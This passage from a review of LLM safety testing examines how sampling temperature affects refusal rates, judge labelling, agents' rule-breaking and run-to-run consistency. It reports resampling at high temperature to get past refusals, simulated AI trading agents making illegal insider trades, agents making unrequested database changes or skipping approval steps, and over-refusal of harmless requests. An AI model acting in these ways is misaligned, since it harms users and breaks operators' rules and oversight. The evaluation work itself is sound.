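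Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested still higher temperatures in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They took prompts that seven open models refused under greedy decoding, and drew ten samples for each at T = 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. At T = 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the samples were still coherent refusals. But depending on the model and the prompt set, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts produced at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. The per-sample average applies to a user who asks once, while the per-prompt range is closer to what someone who can keep trying would see.

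Lowering the temperature can also make a model less safe. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which a model refused a request at 0.9 but complied at 0.7. One pair of responses can't show whether temperature or chance caused the difference, but the example is consistent with the earlier point that a low temperature favours whichever response is already most likely.

### Incoherent output counted as safe

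At high temperatures, a model can produce text too garbled to help anyone. If responses are scored only on whether they fulfil the harmful request, such text will be labelled safe, and the unsafe rate will fall because the output is incoherent. The low compliance that Larsen saw at T = 1 may be an example.

The OLMo sweep shows how much the result can depend on the judge. Latif and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 on both benchmarks. They also used the judge that comes with SORRY-Bench on that benchmark, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 on AILuminate. All figures are percentages of responses judged unsafe or judged to fulfil the request:

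| Temperature | SORRY-Bench, Claude Haiku | SORRY-Bench, own judge | AILuminate, Claude Haiku | AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 4.2 |
| 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 7.5 |

Between T = 1.0 and T = 1.3, one judge's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench more than doubled while the other's fell by almost two thirds. At T = 1.6, the benchmark's own judge classified no responses as fulfilling the request, a result Latif and colleagues attribute to degenerate output. On AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 recorded its highest unsafe rate at the same temperature. A team that used only the SORRY-Bench judge could have reported that the model was completely safe at T = 1.6.

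In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests in encoded form, the judge counts a reply as a refusal if it merely echoes the request or is irrelevant to it. In a temperature sweep, the same rule would wrongly count nonsense as refusals. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) instead gives gibberish its own label and counts it as a failure. This keeps nonsense from making a model look safe, but the failure rate then mixes harmful answers with useless ones. It is better to report separate shares of coherent refusals, coherent non-refusals and incoherent output for each setting.

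Evaluators need to take similar care in how they count missing answers. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model in Latif and colleagues' wider tests, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%.

Flip rates can mislead in the same way. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) measured the flip rate as how often a model changed its judgment when the wording of a case changed. One quantized model had a low flip rate because its competence had collapsed and it no longer responded to differences in wording. A temperature sweep should therefore include a few ordinary tasks to check that the model still works at each setting.

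### Labelling errors counted as flips

Labelling errors affect the flip rate much more than the average unsafe rate. Suppose a model refuses a prompt every time, and the judge mislabels 1% of responses at random. The chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, with five responses and 18.2% with 20. The average unsafe rate would be off by no more than one percentage point.

Larsen measured noise in the judge's labels using prompts whose five responses at T = 0 were exactly the same, so any difference in labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and on 9 of 154 (5.8%) for Qwen 2.5 7B. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at T = 0 were therefore labelling errors, and the number would be about 51 if the 5.8% rate applied to all 876 prompts. The judge's default temperature of 1.0 probably contributed to these errors, so the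 test record should include the judge's decoding settings too.

Judges also differ systematically. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two models, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the responses they agreed on, the flip rate for those models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The drop doesn't measure judge error alone, because the filter also removes responses that really are borderline. Chen and colleagues' judges differed by around 10%.

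The flip rate also depends on the number of labels. Across all four of Larsen's models and all temperatures, it was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. The last figure is less than half the first, and it is the more important one for a tester who cares only about full compliance.

Phrase matching, an older method that looks for openings such as "I'm sorry", has a different bias. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts began with the same few words. At T = 2.0, 43% of samples on refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal phrase, and the rest refused in different words. A phrase matcher may therefore miss more refusals as the temperature rises and exaggerate the loss of safety.

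Even with perfect labels, two identical tests at T = 0 can give different results. The software that runs a model processes many requests together, and the mix of requests changes the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting small rounding differences can change which token scores highest, and the rest of the text then diverges. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, only 12% to 58% of greedy responses were identical between runs, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts changed, though these changes almost cancelled out in the average.

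Latif and colleagues ran their greedy OLMo test twice and got unsafe rates of 3.9% and 3.0% on SORRY-Bench. That gap is as large as the range they saw between T = 0 and T = 1.0. Repeating one setting before a sweep shows how large a difference has to be to exceed run-to-run variation.

### Harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues report results for R2D, an earlier safety training method, at a fixed temperature of 0.6. R2D raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B refused from 73.6% to 98.5%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 11.8% to 71.8%.

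If a model wrongly refuses a harmless question under greedy decoding, a higher temperature should also make it answer some of the time, for the same reason that it weakens justified refusals. Larsen used only harmful prompts, so that study can't show whether this happens. Howard and colleagues included 1,350 prompts that a model should answer, but their measure of how many refusals survive combines justified refusals with mistaken ones. A drop in that measure therefore doesn't always mean that the model has become less safe.

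The same ambiguity affects the remedy that Howard and colleagues propose. Their method first generates the start of a greedy response. If that looks like a refusal, the system completes and returns it. Otherwise, it discards the text and samples at the high temperature. This raised the share of refusals that survived at T = 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3%. They acknowledge that the method also preserves mistaken refusals. A sweep that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous would reveal this problem.

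### Frontier models

Nobody appears to have published a test of refusal across temperatures on a current frontier model. Latif and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but they collected only one response per prompt and did not set a temperature. The unsafe rates were between 2.5% and 5.5%. On each benchmark, these rates were lower than those of the six small open models also tested, although the OLMo version discussed above did about equally well on SORRY-Bench. The results provide a baseline, but they don't include a flip rate or cover other temperatures.

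Results from small models may not hold for frontier models. Prasad and Pal found that instability was greatest in vulnerable models, which suggests that well-trained frontier models may refuse more consistently. But size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model that Howard and colleagues tested, had the largest drop in refusals at T = 2.0 on two of their three prompt sets. Every study described here also tested only single replies, so none shows whether an agent with tools breaks rules more often at a higher temperature.

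Google and Anthropic now fix the temperature of their newest models, so customers can't follow Larsen's advice to use a low temperature for safety-critical work with those models. In a test designed in early 2026, Broadwater treated T = 1.0 as a deliberately stressful setting and left it out of the main comparison. That is now very probably the fixed temperature of Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

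A tester can still send each prompt to those models many times and measure the flip rate at the provider's settings. For a customer who will deploy with the same settings, that rate is the most important figure. The closest substitute for studying how refusals change with temperature is a large open-weight model such as GLM 5.2.

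## Testing risk-taking and rule-breaking at different temperatures

An agent can do harm even when nobody asks it to. A trading agent may trade illegally on inside information to meet a profit target, and a refund agent may pay a doubtful claim to close a case. Researchers often call all such behaviour risk-taking, but the term covers three things that need different tests: a preference for gambles, noise that worsens choices, and willingness to break a rule for gain.

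### How to test each kind

An agent has a *preference for gambles* if it chooses uncertain outcomes over safe ones when it knows the odds. The Cambridge Gambling Task measures this preference by hiding a coin in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player picks a colour and bets between 5% and 95% of its current score on it. The colour shows whether the player can use the odds, and the size of the bet shows how much risk it will take. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave the task to five models. All of them nearly always picked the more common colour, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of their score, while Gemini 1.5 Pro typically bet less than 30%. A preference for gambles isn't necessarily a mistake. With six red boxes and four blue ones, a 95% bet on red has the highest expected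 return, although it loses nearly the whole score 40% of the time.

*Noise* makes an agent pick options that are worse by its own standards. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures this by fitting a formula to an agent's choices:

P(r) = exp(α ηᵣ) / Σₛ exp(α ηₛ)

Here ηᵣ is the expected utility of option r, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value to the agent multiplied by the probability the agent gives it. α measures how closely the agent's choices follow expected utility. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it more reliably picks the option with the highest expected utility. The formula has the same form as the one for temperature, with α in place of 1/T, but it describes whole decisions instead of tokens. A cautious agent and a bold one can have the same α, because the formula separates what an agent values from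 how reliably it acts on those values.

A test of *willingness to break a rule for gain* needs a scenario with a rule, a rewarding action that breaks it, and two controls. In one control the agent has permission to take the action, and in the other the action brings no gain. If the agent takes the action just as often without permission as with it, the rule has no effect. If it breaks the rule just as often when there is nothing to gain, the gain doesn't explain the violations.

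Noise can look like a greater appetite for risk or a greater willingness to break rules. If an agent almost always takes the safe option, more randomness can only increase its share of risky choices, even though its appetite for risk hasn't changed. A tester can distinguish noise from risk appetite with mirrored gambles. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) used a suitable pair in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*. The safe option always paid 0. In one task the risky option paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average of −0.1. In the other it lost 1 point 90% of the time and paid 10 otherwise, for an average of +0.1. A greater appetite for risk would raise the share of risky choices in both tasks, while noise would move both shares towards one half. A tester can mirror a rule-breaking scenario with one in which the rule requires the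 action instead of forbidding it. Noise would make the agent skip required actions as well as take forbidden ones.

### The insider-trading sweep

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that temperature can change how often a model breaks a rule. It reuses a scenario by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which the model plays an AI trading agent that is under pressure and has inside information. A scripted history leads up to one decision, and the test measures how often the model makes the illegal trade.

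The sweep covered seven models at eleven temperatures, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Top-p was 1, so it removed no tokens. Each model answered 300 times at each temperature.

| Model | Violations at T = 0 | Violations at higher temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% | Peak of 53.3% at T = 0.6, then a decline |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% | About 30% from T = 0.7 upwards |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Within 59–76% | Within 59–76%, with a slight decline |
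| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | Near zero | Near zero |

The paper's text describes no temperature result for the seventh model, Llama 3.3 70B.

DeepSeek made the illegal trade in 16 of 300 attempts at T = 0 and in 160 of 300 at T = 0.6, so someone who tested it only at T = 0 might have called it mostly compliant. Qwen's rate rose at even lower temperatures, with more than half of the increase between T = 0 and T = 0.3.

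Libert and colleagues also ran the test six times at the same temperature and found that the rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. The variation was no smaller at low temperatures. Much of it is probably sampling error. If the true rate is 50%, the highest and lowest of six runs of 300 will differ by about 7 points on average. DeepSeek's 48-point rise is far too large for this variation to explain, but the shape of Mistral's decline is less certain. DeepSeek's rate of 5.3% at T = 0 is another sign that a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical outputs, since identical outputs would have given a rate of 0% or 100%.

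*Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), an earlier blog post by two of the paper's authors, describes the same sweep with some different details. It reports six models instead of seven, puts the rates for DeepSeek and Qwen at T = 0 at roughly 3–5%, and says that both rose 10 to 11 times by T = 0.7. The paper's figures agree for DeepSeek but imply an increase of about 18 times for Qwen. Such ratios are unreliable when the starting rate is low. Qwen's 1.7% is five violations in 300 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 3.8%. The rise to 30% could therefore be anywhere from 8-fold to 42-fold, so the change in percentage points is a better guide.

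The results may be flat near zero because the three models reliably refuse to trade on inside information, or because their training taught them to recognise this published scenario. Libert and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. A service that ignores the requested temperature can also produce flat results.

The sweep also does not show which kind of risk-taking increased. DeepSeek's peak rate is close to 50%, which could reflect a real willingness to break the law in about half of cases, or noise in a decision between two options. A control in which the trade was legal would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the sweep did not include one.

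### Experiments in which temperature changed little

Temperature had almost no effect in several economic experiments. Horowitz and Plonsky had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between the same two options 100 times, with feedback after every choice. They tried temperatures of 0.2, 1 and 2, found "very little impact", and reported detailed results only for T = 1. The software repeated the question whenever a model answered anything other than A or B, so the results don't show whether high temperatures produced more invalid answers.

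Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested whether models choose consistently. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two assets with equal chances of being the only one to pay out. The returns changed each round. The researchers scored the choices with an index that equals 1 when a fixed set of preferences could explain them all, and falls as they contradict each other. At default settings, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.980 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.953. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 had no significant effect on any model's score. A second version, in which the model divided the points between itself and another player, gave the same result.

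This is evidence about noise but not about appetite for risk. A model that always split its points equally would score 1, and so would a model that always put everything on the asset with the higher return, so the index would not change if a new temperature turned the first into the second. Wang and colleagues also ran a game that measures appetite for risk, in which players decide how many of 100 boxes to open when one contains a bomb, but they didn't vary the temperature in it.

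Li and colleagues tested risk appetite more directly. Besides the Cambridge task, they used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks without knowing the payoffs. Two decks offer large immediate rewards but worse long-run returns than the other two, which offer smaller rewards. As a robustness check, they repeated both tasks with GPT-4o at temperatures of 0 and 0.5 instead of the default of 1. Choice patterns stayed "qualitatively unchanged". They repeated each variant only ten times, which is enough to rule out a reversal in behaviour but could miss a moderate shift in the average bet.

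### The expected-utility study

Helzner found that temperature had an effect. Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two kinds of decision. In one, the model chose which of two to four insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, it chose between gambles on urns whose contents were either known or partly unknown. Each model made 300 choices at each of five temperatures.

GPT-4o followed expected utility less closely as the temperature rose. In the urn task, the estimates of α were 110.4 at T = 0, 106.9 at T = 0.3, 99.5 at T = 0.7, 84.0 at T = 1 and 52.2 at T = 1.5. The slopes below give the change in α for each increase of 1 in temperature, with 90% intervals:

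| Model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

The intervals for Claude include zero, but temperature may still have affected it. Helzner calculated that the insurance test could reliably detect a slope for Claude only if it was steeper than about −36, so the test could have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The estimated probability that GPT-4o's slope is steeper than Claude's in that task is about 82%, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

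The temperature setting may also not mean the same thing for both models, because the same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness at different providers, as Helzner notes in *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (2026). The models also wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble before choosing, and both steps used the same temperature, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o's assessments or its final choices became noisier.

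More than half of the drop in the urn task came between T = 1 and T = 1.5. The consistency tests and the Iowa and Cambridge tasks used no temperatures above T = 1, which may be one reason they showed so little effect.

### Why close decisions are more sensitive

The results are easier to reconcile if temperature matters when a model is divided between options, and matters little when one option dominates. The temperature formula predicts this for a choice between two actions that depends on a single token:

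| Share of risky choices at T = 1 | At T = 0.7 | At T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | Below 0.001% |
| 30% | 23% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 77% | 94% |

An agent that almost never takes the risky action at T = 1 still almost never takes it at lower temperatures. The relative change in the action's probability is large, but a test with 300 samples would not detect it. The largest absolute changes occur when one option is more likely than the others but not close to certain.

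In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) gave GPT-4o a shopping task in which it chose between two brands of nappies, Pampers and Huggies, or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents, with 1,000 runs per price at T = 1. Below 30 cents, GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers. Its choices varied most at 34 cents, where it chose Pampers about half the time. They then varied the temperature with Pampers at 31 cents, where GPT-4o had a clear but not overwhelming favourite. Low temperatures increased the favourite's share, and high temperatures made the shares more equal.

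Changing the temperature can change an agent's average behavior as well as how much that behavior varies. For example, if an agent bets 5% of its funds with a probability of 0.8 and 95% with a probability of 0.2 at T = 1, its average bet is 23%. With the same token scores, the average is about 10% at T = 0.5 and 31% at T = 1.5. A tester who looked only at averages might conclude that a higher temperature makes the agent more willing to take risks, although its scores for the two bets never changed.

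Helzner's estimates of α for GPT-4o imply that temperature matters more when the options are close in expected utility. If two gambles differ by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o would choose the better one 90% of the time at T = 0 and 74% of the time at T = 1.5. If they differ by 0.1, it would choose the better one more than 99% of the time at both temperatures.

A rate near 50% across many decisions can occur even when no individual decision is close. In one of Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks, GPT-4o mini chose each option about half the time when given its history as a chat. Yet every choice matched the rule of taking whichever option paid more in the previous round. One option dominated at each step, so temperature could do little to change the choice. To find out whether a decision is close, a tester has to repeat the same prompt, including the history, and see whether the answers differ.

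The single-token formula fits the insider-trading results only loosely. If Qwen's rate was 30% at T = 0.7, the formula predicts 23% at T = 0.5, close to the roughly 25% in the blog post. But it also predicts 36% at T = 1, where Qwen's rate stayed near 30%. For a model that breaks the rule 60% of the time at T = 1, the formula predicts 98% at T = 0.1, yet Mistral's rate never exceeded 76%. The drop in DeepSeek's rate after T = 0.6 doesn't fit either, because under the formula the less likely option can only become more likely as the temperature rises.

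A likely reason is that models write text before they commit to an action. Even in the shopping task, GPT-4o usually began with words like "I would choose" before naming a brand. Sun and Zhang point out that temperature also affects these early words, which in turn change the probabilities of the final choice. An agent that writes several paragraphs of reasoning before a trade has many more points where a different word could change its action.

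### Limits of the evidence

The strongest result comes from one published scenario, and the scenario's wording may affect violation rates more than temperature does. When Libert and colleagues changed details such as names, formatting and phrasing, DeepSeek's violation rate varied by 70.7 percentage points and Qwen's by 48.7. Llama 3.3 70B's rate ranged from 0% to 88.7%, while Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the trade in 27,000 attempts. These results aren't exactly comparable with the temperature sweep, because a companion post, *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, gives a top-p of 0.95 for the wording tests.

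Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for opinions and values in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. Across five models and more than 1.2 million choices, the task in which a question appeared, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post, changed the answers far more than temperature did. A temperature sweep that uses only one version of a scenario could therefore miss the version in which the agent is almost evenly split between options.

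The insider-trading and economic experiments mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and results for current frontier models may differ. Some evidence suggests that newer models can still split between choices in less familiar situations. Libert and colleagues wrote three new scenarios and used them to test nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one, a customer asks a financial company's agent about its data policy, and the agent has instructions to send a link instead of answering directly. Six of the nine models had average disclosure rates near 50%. Some of these averages may combine wordings that almost always led to disclosure with wordings that almost never did. All of these tests ran at T = 0.7, so they don't show whether temperature would have changed the result.

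The models also had nothing real to gain or lose. The insider-trading test ended after one scripted decision, whereas a deployed trading agent would see the result of its trade and decide what to do next. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the imaginary returns in the investment task by 1,000, the consistency score of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.980 to 0.802, although no temperature from 0 to 1 had changed it significantly. Test scenarios should therefore use sums of money close to those the deployed agent will handle.

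## Testing whether an agent acts the same way twice

A violation rate is an average over many runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent handles the same case the same way each time. To test this, a tester gives the agent the same task repeatedly and compares the runs at three levels: the text the agent writes, the sequence of tools it calls, and the outcome, which is the state it leaves behind. Every run has to start from the same state. If the first run cancels a booking and the second finds it already cancelled, the runs will differ because their starting states were different.

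### Which differences matter

For safety, the outcome usually matters most. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three of five runs and denies the identical request in the other two. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The airline agent would score 0.04.

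Varied paths to the same outcome are often harmless. It rarely matters whether an agent looks up the customer or the order first, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with several routes to a solution may cope better with unexpected obstacles. However, varied paths also make an agent's work harder to audit.

The steps an agent takes matter when a step has effects of its own or when a rule covers their order. If approval must come first, an agent that pays a refund and then asks for approval has broken the rule, even though it may leave the same final records as one that asks first. Opening a confidential file may not change the final records either. A tester should therefore check both the outcome and every step that the rules require or forbid. Differences in wording matter mainly when the text is itself the action, as in an email to a customer.

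### A study of repeated tool calls

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared agents' tool calls and final replies across repeated runs of the same office tasks. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs. The tasks involved ten simulated tools, such as tools for searching emails and creating calendar events. Each tool always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Yagubyan set the temperature to 1.0, the default at most providers, to measure the agents as people deploy them.

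For two runs of the same task, the similarity of their tool sequences is

1 − (edits / length of the longer sequence)

where "edits" is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. If one run searches the emails, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact, one edit separates them and the similarity is 0.67. A second measure compares the arguments at each step, such as the recipient of an email. It divides the number of argument values that both runs share by the number of distinct values in either.

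The average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word. Vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" lowered argument similarity to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks.

Yagubyan counted a run as correct if it called the required tools and its arguments and final reply matched expected patterns, but did not compare the states in which the runs ended. Where tool sequences were more similar, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were less similar. Argument consistency had no detectable relation to success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. That conclusion is too broad for safety purposes. Suppose two runs send an email with the same recipient and subject but different body text. They share two of four distinct values, so they score 0.5.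 If only the recipient differs, the score is also 0.5, although the second email may have gone to a stranger. It's better to compare recipients, amounts, file paths and permissions separately from free text.

The link between tool sequences and success also needs some caution, because a run that left out a required tool was wrong by definition and usually differed from the others. Hard tasks may also lower both consistency and success. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, examined this in 8,000 runs on questions that required searching several documents. All four models were more accurate on questions where their actions varied little. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and remained for the other three models, though it was weak for two of them.

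### pass^k and pass@k

Two similar-looking measures summarise repeated runs. *pass^k* is the probability that all of k runs succeed, and *pass@k* is the probability that at least one does. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the runs are independent:

pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each run succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all eight runs succeed (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@8) is almost exactly 100%. pass@k suits work where someone can discard bad attempts, such as writing code that has to pass tests. When an agent issues refunds or deletes files, every run has consequences, so pass^k is the relevant measure. If "success" means breaking no rule, then 1 − pass^k is the chance of at least one violation in k runs.

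Agents with the same average success rate over a set of tasks can have different pass^k scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. Another that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average but a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent's failures are also easier to manage, because the operator can identify the tasks it fails and avoid assigning them to it.

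In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each one 20 times per model. They requested a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1 for the models below. Software compared the final database with the correct one, so any valid path could pass, but a missing, wrong or extra change counted as a failure.

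| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 86.8% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Claude passed almost twice as many tasks every time. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 differ even more. Kimi K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, yet only 68 of them reliably. (The pass^20 column is mostly a little higher than the counts imply, because the paper's estimate gives partial credit to a task passed in, say, 19 runs out of 20.)

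Some of this variation has causes other than the agents' own decoding. Another model simulated the customer at a temperature of 0.3 and phrased its replies differently from run to run. Li and colleagues also counted technical errors as failures.

Many failures involved unwanted actions, not just unfinished work. In 43% of the 79,853 failed runs analysed, the database contained a change that the task didn't call for. In 81% of the failed runs, the agent changed something and then ended the conversation normally, so a tester who looked only at the last message could easily have missed the failure.

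*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar gap on a different benchmark. A Claude Sonnet agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time.

### Why T = 0 does not guarantee identical output

The repeated refusal tests described earlier gave different texts even under greedy decoding, because of small rounding differences. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025, traces the cause step by step:

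1. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.
2. Computing the token scores requires very long sums, which a chip spreads over many cores working in parallel.
3. A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each core can work out whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then combine the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions.
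4. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at different times.
5. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, a tiny difference can change which one greedy decoding takes.

Thinking Machines show that a server produces exactly the same numbers when it receives exactly the same batch twice. The unpredictable order in which cores finish their work is therefore not the main cause of differences between runs, although it is a common explanation.

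Researchers asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the operations that added numbers in an order that depended on batch size with versions that always use the same order, and all 1,000 texts came out identical.

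The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix. Only whoever runs the model can install the fix, so customers who use a model through an API have to rely on the provider to install it.

In an agent, one different token can lead to a different tool call and so to a different run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. Runs of the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. Scores still varied when the whole benchmark was repeated at T = 0, with Qwen3-32B, for example, solving between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems in one setup. Scores varied at least as much at T = 0 as at the temperatures that the models' developers recommend,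 although ten repetitions per setting are too few to detect a small difference.

### The choice facing an operator

An operator who can still set the temperature has reasons to choose a low one. Runs tend to be more alike, so a developer who sees a failure has a better chance of reproducing it and checking that a fix works. But a low temperature also makes an agent repeat its most likely error. If a refund agent usually misreads a clause in the returns policy, it would misread the clause practically every time under greedy decoding. One test of that clause would reveal the problem, but if nobody ran that test, every affected customer would lose out. Low temperatures can also cause loops, as Google warned for Gemini 3.

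At a higher temperature, an agent's errors differ from run to run. This makes them harder to reproduce, but the operator can take disagreement between runs as a sign that something is wrong. There is no such sign when the agent repeats the same mistake every time. In Mehta's study, which used a temperature of 0.7, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where its actions hardly varied, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. The true shares are probably lower, because some of these errors were correct answers in a form that the scoring rejected.

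Temperature can also affect how often an agent succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 31.4% of problems at T = 1 but only 20.4% at T = 0 in the same setup. Devstral-2 solved about 64% at both T = 0.2 and T = 0. There is no single best temperature, so an operator has to measure success and rule-breaking at each candidate setting.

Operators investigating incidents shouldn't rely on reproducing a run, whatever the temperature. A complete log of the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results shows what happened even if no later run matches it. Logging is the only option with the newest Claude and Gemini models, because customers can't change their temperature. For those customers, Yagubyan's results for vague requests support the providers' advice to write clearer instructions.

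### Consistent but unsafe

None of these measures shows that an agent is safe. Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above £200, and a tester gives two agents the same £350 claim 20 times. Agent A checks the order and pays without asking for approval in every run. Agent B checks the order, asks for approval and then pays in 18 runs, but skips the request for approval in the other two.

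| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of tool sequences | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Consistency in keeping the rule, (2p − 1)² | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Runs that break the rule | 100% | 10% |
| Estimated chance of keeping the rule in 8 runs | 0% | 43% |

Agent A is perfectly consistent and breaks the rule every time. Agent B breaks it a tenth as often, though it still isn't safe enough to use without supervision. If the tester counted a run as successful whenever the customer received the right amount, Agent A would have a perfect pass^k. Flip rates on harmful prompts have the same problem, because a model that always complies has a flip rate of zero.

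Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants. They also exclude safety from their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic violation. A tester can avoid Agent A's misleading score by counting a refund without approval as a failure, even when the amount is correct.

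## Estimating failures that a few samples will miss

Twenty runs were enough to show that Agent B skips the approval step, because it did so in a tenth of them. If it skipped the step only once in 1,000 runs, a 20-run test would miss the failure 98% of the time, yet a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a day would still pay about ten of them without approval. Testers therefore need a way to estimate failures across a much larger number of runs from a limited number of samples.

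### From one run to many

Let p be the *per-sample failure rate*, the probability that one output or run is unsafe under stated settings. The earlier formula for steps within a run also applies to whole runs. If N runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The expected number of failures is N × p. With p = 0.1% and N = 1,000, the expected number is 1 and the chance of at least one failure is 63%. With N = 10,000, the expected number is 10 and the chance of at least one is almost 100%.

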